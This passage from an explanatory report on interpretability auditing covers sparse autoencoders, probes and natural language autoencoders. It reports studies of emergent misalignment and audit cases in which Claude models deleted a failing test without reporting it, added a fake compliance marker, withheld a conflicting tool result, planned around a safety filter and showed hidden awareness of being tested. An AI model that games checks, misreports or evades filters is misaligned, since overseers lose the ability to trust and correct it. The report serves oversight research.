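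A label is a guess about when a feature fires, and a second language model can test it. In a test called fuzzing, this model reads the label and some passages with marked tokens, then tries to pick out the passages where the marked tokens activate the feature. Researchers can also choose features using examples that people have sorted. *Steering LLMs?* took this approach and found SAEs much better at steering than AxBench had reported, although still not quite as good as prompting.

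Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of labels, so the auditor ranks the features by how much they differ between two sets of recordings. For feature i, the difference is

Δᵢ = (average of fᵢ in the suspect set) - (average of fᵢ in the comparison set)

The two sets can be suspect and ordinary responses from one model, or they can come from a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. This comparison is the difference of means from the previous section, applied to features instead of raw numbers, so features for topic or length can again rank highly.

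The auditor then tests the top features by steering. If a feature helps cause the suspect behaviour, adding it to the ordinary model's activations should produce that behaviour, and subtracting it from the suspect model's activations should reduce it.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

OpenAI used this procedure to investigate emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for what had changed inside the model.

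The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. All the incorrect datasets caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

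Wang and colleagues then trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's pre-training text. They recorded activations on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models. They took 1,000 candidates from this ranking and steered GPT-4o with each. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

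The strongest of these was the tenth feature in the ranking, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

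These labels suggest an explanation for emergent misalignment. GPT-4o may have learned many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including some who give bad advice on purpose. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen these characters, because they make the training answers more likely, and the model would also pick up the rest of their behaviour. The researchers found some support for this in o3-mini, a reasoning model. After they rewarded it for inaccurate answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned alternative personas, such as a "bad boy" persona.

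The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. It also gave an early warning when the researchers mixed good and bad training examples. The feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests. These models would have passed a standard behavioural test, so the feature is valuable to an auditor, although by then the researchers knew which feature to watch.

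Which features were active also depended on the kind of bad data. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, and these models also gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement instead. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Steering with another feature, for sarcasm and satire, could cause factual errors.

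Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it. The models they compared differed by only a short, narrow round of training, so the change was likely to stand out. They also ranked the features without the 44 prompts, using only text from the fine-tuning datasets. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still in the top 100, so an auditor who read the labels might have noticed them. But it is unclear how the auditor would test which features matter without knowing the misbehaviour in advance.

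Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis with a stricter comparison on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model, they fine-tuned one version on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and another on good answers in the same field, so that changes caused by the subject alone would cancel out. The versions trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and those trained on good answers did so less than 0.5% of the time.

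In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. But most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment, and the size of a feature's increase did not predict the effect of steering with it. An auditor who chose features only by the size of their increase could therefore pick the wrong ones. Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 candidates per model, mainly by their labels, and about 20% of these could induce misalignment. Steering with the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning produced them at most 35% of the time.

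To check whether any feature would have the same effect, the researchers also steered Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 with 50 random features from the same top 200. Even at their best settings, these produced misaligned answers only 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. The labels were therefore a useful guide, although most of the chosen features had little effect.

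Subtracting features gave less predictable results. In Gemma 2, subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. But subtracting the features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not remove it across all three fields, so a feature that can cause a behaviour may not be the one that caused it in the model under audit.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the causal features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but it did when a language model rewrote the same content as questions and answers. The texts that most strongly activate a feature can help an auditor label it, but they may not be the kind of training data that caused the problem.

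### Crosscoders

Both studies applied one SAE to two versions of a model, which works only if fine-tuning has left the activations broadly similar. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer training may require crosscoders. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models together. Each feature has a single value for a given token but two directions, aᵢ for model A and bᵢ for model B. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

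x̂_A = Σ fᵢaᵢ and x̂_B = Σ fᵢbᵢ

and the loss is

‖x_A - x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B - x̂_B‖² + α Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

The auditor compares the lengths of the two directions. If the lengths are similar, both models use the feature. If aᵢ has a length close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in model B, so fine-tuning A into B may have created it.

The penalty can make a shared feature look new. Suppose a concept contributes 0.04 to the original model's activation and 2.0 to the fine-tuned model's. With α at 0.1, the penalty takes 0.05 off each, as in the earlier example, so the crosscoder records 0 and 1.95. The auditor would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had created a concept it had only strengthened.

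A crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature has a penalty of αf(‖a‖ + ‖b‖), and the penalties for two separate features, αf‖a‖ and αf‖b‖, add up to the same amount, so the loss doesn't favor the shared version. Limiting the number of active features helps, because a shared feature then counts as one and the separate features count as two. Before reporting a feature as new, an auditor should still look for it in the original model, for example with a linear probe.

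### What a dictionary can miss or invent

Every SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained. If an SAE explains 90% of the variance, the unexplained part is still about 32% as long as a typical centred activation, because the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32. The behaviour under investigation could depend on that part.

Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, calls this unexplained part "dark matter" and shows that much of it is not random noise. A linear formula could predict a significant fraction of it, and SAEs of different sizes had trouble with largely the same tokens, so a bigger dictionary may not solve the problem. Keeping the SAE fixed and fine-tuning the model around it reduced the resulting loss in prediction quality by 30% to 55%. But this changes the model, so an auditor could not assume that findings about the fine-tuned version hold for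 the original.

Some of the error may come from treating each concept as a single direction. Engels found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which need two dimensions. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that newer methods can represent a rabbit in a vision model with a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

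A feature can also stay at zero on text that fits its label. Suppose a model represents medicine as (1, 0) and insulin as (0, 1), so that a text about insulin, which is also about medicine, gives (1, 1). Separate features for medicine and insulin describe this text with values that add up to 2, while a single feature along the diagonal needs a value of only about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the insulin feature already includes medicine, and the medicine feature then stays at zero on texts about insulin. Researchers call this feature absorption. An auditor who used the medicine feature to find every medical conversation would miss the ones about insulin.

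Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the opposite error, in which features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might also fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different dictionaries, because training starts from random weights and the loss can have several equally good solutions. One dictionary might have a single feature for cats, while another has two features that point in the same direction, one active on black cats and the other on all other cats. Both would give the same reconstructions and penalties. Astral Codex Ten notes that different teams have produced different maps of the same model. A concept missing from one dictionary may therefore still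 be present in the model. An auditor with enough compute should train a second SAE from a different random starting point and check whether important features reappear.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so any concepts an SAE seems to find in it can't have been learned. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well on the fuzzing test as those from the trained models, though the gap was larger in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for each token in place of its usual one, and the scores fell almost to chance.

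One possible explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, it can remain recognisable after many layers of random weights, and the SAE can learn a feature for it. Consistent with this, the features of the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract.

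Heap and colleagues also point to two earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random networks, one of small one-layer language models and one of models trained on chess games. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* considered the new result valid but thought the automatic labelling partly explained it. The result shows that an auditor can't treat a plausible label, or a high score for it, as evidence that the model has learned a concept. The persona features have stronger support, because steering with them changed the behaviour of working models.

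### Using features as monitors

A developer or auditor who wants to monitor a model for a known problem can train a linear probe on its raw activations, so an SAE is worth using for this task only if it improves on that probe. Engels compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on raw activations, testing how many examples they needed and how well they handled new kinds of data. The results were negative for SAEs. Tillman and Mossing describe two other comparisons from 2025 in which SAE-based methods rarely beat the best alternative.

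Their own results with GPT-4o were more favourable. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The simplest probe used the activation at the last token. The SAE probe used the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and took each feature's highest value in the passage. A third method, prompted probing, added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and used the activation at the last token of the prompt.

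Taking each feature's highest value across all tokens was crucial for the SAE probe. If a harassment feature has a value of 8 at one token and 0 at the other 499, its average is 0.016 but its maximum is 8. The same step made the raw probe worse, probably because a single number in a raw activation has no clear meaning on its own.

With plenty of labelled examples, the SAE probe performed about as well as prompted probing. Prompted probing needed fewer examples, but the model has to process the passage again along with the question. An SAE probe can reuse the activations from the original response, so most of its computation happens earlier, in training the SAE. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend prompted probing when there is spare computing power while the model is in use, and SAE probes when there is not. For harassment, a probe with just ten features, few enough for an auditor to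 read through, was competitive when it had enough training data.

The SAE probe was less dependable on new kinds of data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and did the same with conversations and single messages. The SAE probe generalised worse than the raw probe in two of the four comparisons. On film reviews, where the last token seems to hold most of the information about sentiment, the SAE probe did worse than the last-token methods when there were few examples. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

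Probes that need no extra prompt may be safer if the model is untrustworthy. A model that judges its own outputs might learn to label unsafe ones as safe, and asking it to judge them could trigger this behaviour. A probe that reads activations from the original response avoids that trigger. Companies have started to use SAE probes in products. Goodfire lists an October 2025 project with the technology company Rakuten that uses them to detect personal information.

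SAEs probably have a clearer advantage in discovery, because researchers can use them to find features that nobody had thought to look for, which they can't do with a probe. Few people investigating the effects of insecure code would have collected examples of satirical advice, but Wang and colleagues found that feature through the ranking. They report that they immediately had hypotheses to test with the SAE, and that they made progress faster than with simpler representation engineering methods. A flawed dictionary can still be useful for discovery, because later experiments can rule out the bad leads, but it is much weaker as evidence that a model has no hidden problem.

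### Are individual neurons already readable?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed unreadable. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number for each token, and many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish this view, argued in an essay that it was mostly mistaken.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V-shaped contours, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. When he translated the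 Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found that both contained "pr" words.

Cammarata argues that neurons usually collect related meanings as they develop. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, quoted on the blog thezvi, he counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron (its "poles") separately. About 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

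Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, whose neurons he had studied at OpenAI in 2023. At that time he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Because both figures are for the same model, comparing them is fairer than comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen. But some of the increase may come from a looser standard for what counts as one meaning.

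Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes this objection. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and IBTimes UK reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture of a model. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks.

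If Cammarata is right, auditors could avoid several problems with SAEs. Neurons are part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary, and there is no reconstruction error or dependence on a random starting point. But a list of neurons would still be long and incomplete. If the sample from GPT-2 XL is representative, about 92,000 of its neurons do not have a single main meaning. An auditor looking for something like the toxic persona would also have to work out which neurons jointly produce it.

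Readable neurons would not make the residual stream readable, because its individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Balsam considers the components that contain the neurons fairly tractable already, but he expects the residual stream and the attention components, which move information between tokens, to need other methods.

Cammarata thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out one concept such as deception, because each neuron researchers understand helps them interpret others. Two large interpretability teams have moved away from such ambitious goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering models to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress.

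Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to concentrate on breaking models into interpretable components, and now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. The team also investigates incidents in which Claude has behaved badly, which often requires finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

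## Describing activations in words with natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a paragraph of English, whereas a list of active features leaves the auditor to work out what they mean together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. Anthropic has used NLAs in its audits of several Claude models, mainly to look for things a model represents but does not write down.

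### Training the two models

The two language models in an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser is a full copy, prompted to describe a vector. The researchers insert the activation into the prompt where a word's vector would normally go, and the verbaliser describes it in four or five short passages. The activation reconstructor is a shorter copy that ends at the layer where the researchers recorded the activation. It receives only the description and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

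A copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a word, so without further training its descriptions are nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off texts at random points and recorded the activation at the last remaining token. Claude Opus 4.5 read each shortened text and wrote a summary listing the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. These summaries are Claude's guesses about what another model might be processing. The researchers first trained the verbaliser to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

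The next stage uses no summaries. Both models train to reduce the reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h - AR(z)‖²

Here h is the real activation, rescaled to length 1, z is the verbaliser's description, and AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor builds from z. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output towards h in small steps. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards and become more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

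The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. When descriptions are accurate, it is because of the warm start and because accurate descriptions often help the reconstructor.

### What a score of 0.7 leaves out

Researchers report an NLA's performance as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 - L / (average of ‖h - h̄‖²)

An NLA that always output the average activation, h̄, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and h̄, and 0.15 between the reconstructions and the originals, the score is 1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

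At a score of 0.7, the missing part is about 55% as long as a typical centred activation, by the same calculation as for SAEs, and it may contain what the auditor is looking for. The score doesn't cover the activation's original length, which the rescaling removes, or any other layer.

A high score doesn't show that the descriptions are true either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can score well by identifying an activation without explaining what it does. Its example is a description that combines a list of words on which the state is active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case the claim could be false without affecting the score.

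*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer 2026 MATS programme, supports this argument with an experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment trained an NLA from warm-start summaries that Claude had been asked to fill with false statements. After full training, this NLA had an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normal one. But a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA.

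The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain the high score. An NLA trained only on the passage about the last token scored 0.67. When the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, training removed it within 100 steps. Training seems to remove material that doesn't help the reconstructor, but it can leave false statements. In the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

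### Case studies from Anthropic's audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend forming hypotheses from the descriptions and testing them with other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they investigated why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

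The researchers searched the descriptions from five such conversations, each with a different language. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared early and often, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger test of the cause, but finding them is good evidence that the descriptions led the researchers toward the right explanation.

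In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

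To check this, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote the answer, it drew on both the tool's result and its own, but more strongly on its own. The graph therefore supports the claim about the earlier answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model intended to deceive.

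The evidence is weaker for unstated reasoning about graders. Anthropic reports an example in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of the model and its tests. An early version of the model was told not to use macros, but used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's output described this as a "compliance marker" for potential checkers and as a trick. The model's written output contained no such reasoning.

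In a second transcript, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. The NLA descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but none for graders was. Anthropic suspects that its SAE had not learned one. Anthropic did not test whether the reasoning about graders affected the model's output in either case.

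Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test on a simpler example. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did.

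The steering result shows that the description captured something that affects the model's choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about what will earn a reward. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

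NLAs and SAEs can also give different impressions of the same action. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script, the model planned a way around the filter. SAE features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the NLA descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed that the model was circumventing a check but did not show that it considered this wrong. An auditor who looked only at the features might have assumed that the model thought it was doing something wrong.

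### Measuring unstated evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Auditors can search its written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but it can recognise one without saying so. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, it declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

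To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader model flagged the transcript if at least one description referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader model agreed with them 97% of the time.

The method flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts from ordinary use inside Anthropic, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the researchers treated 4% as a rough estimate of the background rate. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated that it was being tested. However, a result of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true background rate of about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluations only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary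 use.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested. Instead, the researchers made three comparisons in which this belief should become stronger or weaker, and checked whether the flag rate changed accordingly:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use, where the flag rate was generally lower.
- They steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt that mentioned testing and on a similar prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction raised the flag rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
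- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound. The flag rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results show that the NLA detects something related to being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that what it detects could be the artificial style of the prompts or the benchmark format, since these would change in the same way. The same objection applies to the steering test if the direction also represents artificial prompts.

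The flag rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. The rate also depends on how many tokens the auditor reads. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of transcripts when the auditor read 50 tokens from each, and about 18% when the auditor read 200.

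The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the stated suspicion took up only a small part of them. If it took up 1% of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement showed no awareness, so sampling was not the only problem.

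A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer an NLA because the question might make the model notice clues it had missed earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that linear probes may also avoid these problems.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read the activation just before each of the model's turns instead of at random points. After removing scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring from its automated audits, it found that 83.0% of the remaining turns showed no evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unstated. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding use, seven (0.3%) showed unstated awareness and none showed stated awareness. These figures count turns, so they aren't directly comparable with the Opus 4.6 figures, which count transcripts.

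Anthropic also tried a difference-of-means probe, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA. The two methods did flag some of the same transcripts, which makes those cases more convincing. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, steering against evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, which suggests that the awareness affects behaviour.

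Later Claude models have raised similar concerns. Anthropic says the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". It describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading as significant, and says the model does not always put either into words. The written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, like that of Claude Mythos 5.2, may also reveal less than before. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found it harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

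### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA's description included the name of a historical source that the text did not mention. False claims are usually related to the text's subject, so they are hard to spot without checking the text.

NLA claims about broad themes are more reliable than claims about details. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about other details, according to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. This NLA had a lower FVE than the one for Qwen2.5-7B (0.61 against 0.70), yet its claims were much more accurate. Although the two teams judged accuracy separately, this is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of accuracy.

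Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had appeared in earlier descriptions. So an auditor should give more weight to a theme that appears at many tokens than to a striking sentence that appears at one. But neighbouring activations have a lot in common, so their descriptions are not independent evidence.

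These accuracy figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Auditors most want to use the NLA's claims about the model's own reasoning, but nobody knows how accurate those are.

Reconstruction error is a poor test of whether a claim in a description is true. Removing true claims from the Opus 4.6 descriptions increased the error more than removing false ones, but only on average. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this more strictly on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each activation, it compared reconstructions from the NLA's own description and from alternative descriptions to see which matched the activation most closely.

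The NLA's description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", it won only 60.2% of the time (chance is 50%). This result is from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so it may be no better than chance. On average, a false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

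Training can reduce confabulation somewhat. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* added a short final stage in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This substantially improved accuracy on Qwen3-8B, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because vague claims are less likely to be wrong.

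### Testing for hidden codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which, for example, unusual word choices might carry information that no human reader would notice. The descriptions could then score well even if their ordinary meaning was irrelevant. Some early NLAs without a warm start did degenerate into garbled text even as their FVE rose.

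To test whether the descriptions carried a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, which changed their form but kept their meaning. If the NLA relied on particular words or their order, these changes should have lowered the FVE sharply, but the drops were small and did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but this also removed real information.

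Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion for the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, where a typical rewording did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting a description of another conversation. However, about 5% of the rewordings did more than 25% as much damage, and a reader could not predict which ones. The tests make a widespread code unlikely in these NLAs, but they can't rule one out in an NLA with more training.

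### The choice of layer and tokens

Each of the Claude NLAs reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, so an auditor who finds nothing with one may be missing information that is clearer at another layer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the version of Haiku 3.5 that has a hidden motivation, the explanations from an NLA just before the middle of the model often mentioned the motivation, while those from one two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits.

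One solution is to give the verbaliser activations from several layers at once. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on models with secret words, using 28 layers of Qwen3-8B. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the standard NLA had done better with activations from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. The multilayer NLA recovered these words more often and did about as well or better on the other tests.

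The same researchers found that the best number of tokens to average depends on what the auditor is looking for. The secret words appeared mainly in descriptions from the start of the model's turn, so averaging over more tokens made them harder to recover. They also set Qwen tasks it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Evidence of the fabrication appeared throughout the made-up passage, so averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage.

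The compute required limits how much of a transcript an auditor can cover. The verbaliser produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute; for the open model Gemma 3 27B, the stage after the warm start took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. An auditor may not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model, though, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that existing ones work on lightly fine-tuned versions with little loss of FVE.

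### What the descriptions add to the transcript

An NLA is only worth using if it gives the auditor information that the transcript does not. Many of the original tests could not show this, because a language model given the full text would probably have done well on them too.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* therefore looked for knowledge that Qwen3-8B has but cannot easily report. The researchers asked Qwen to identify the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 read only the text and was much more accurate than Qwen was with either source, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA for such questions.

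Results were less promising for explaining why the model had made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a mark next to the correct answer, then one with the mark next to a wrong answer. They used the NLA to judge whether the misleading mark had caused Qwen's error. Neither longer training nor the improved design helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. If so, auditors will have to change the prompt and run the model again to find out.

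### Asking questions with activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being tested. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers. They might instruct a model to discuss quantum mechanics, for example, and then train the oracle to identify the topic from an activation later in the conversation. (Anthropic's earlier reports used "activation oracle" for what it now calls an activation verbaliser, so the term can be confusing.)

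Oracles are convenient when the auditor already knows what to ask, since an NLA's description may omit the property of interest. But they depend on training examples with known answers, which are hard to get for a model's hidden reasoning. The question can also influence the answer. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle could answer "yes" based on the question alone. An NLA description that mentions Russian without that question is better evidence, and in the case of the wrong-language replies, the auditors would hardly have known to ask.

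Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles from their Opus 4.6 verbaliser. These did better than oracles trained directly from Opus 4.6, but first training the model to reproduce the text before an activation took less compute and often worked just as well. The oracles gave confident false answers, and simple rewording of a question raised or lowered their scores by up to 10%. An auditor who uses one should ask the same question in several ways and include activations for which the correct answer is no.

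## Drawing maps with t-SNE and UMAP

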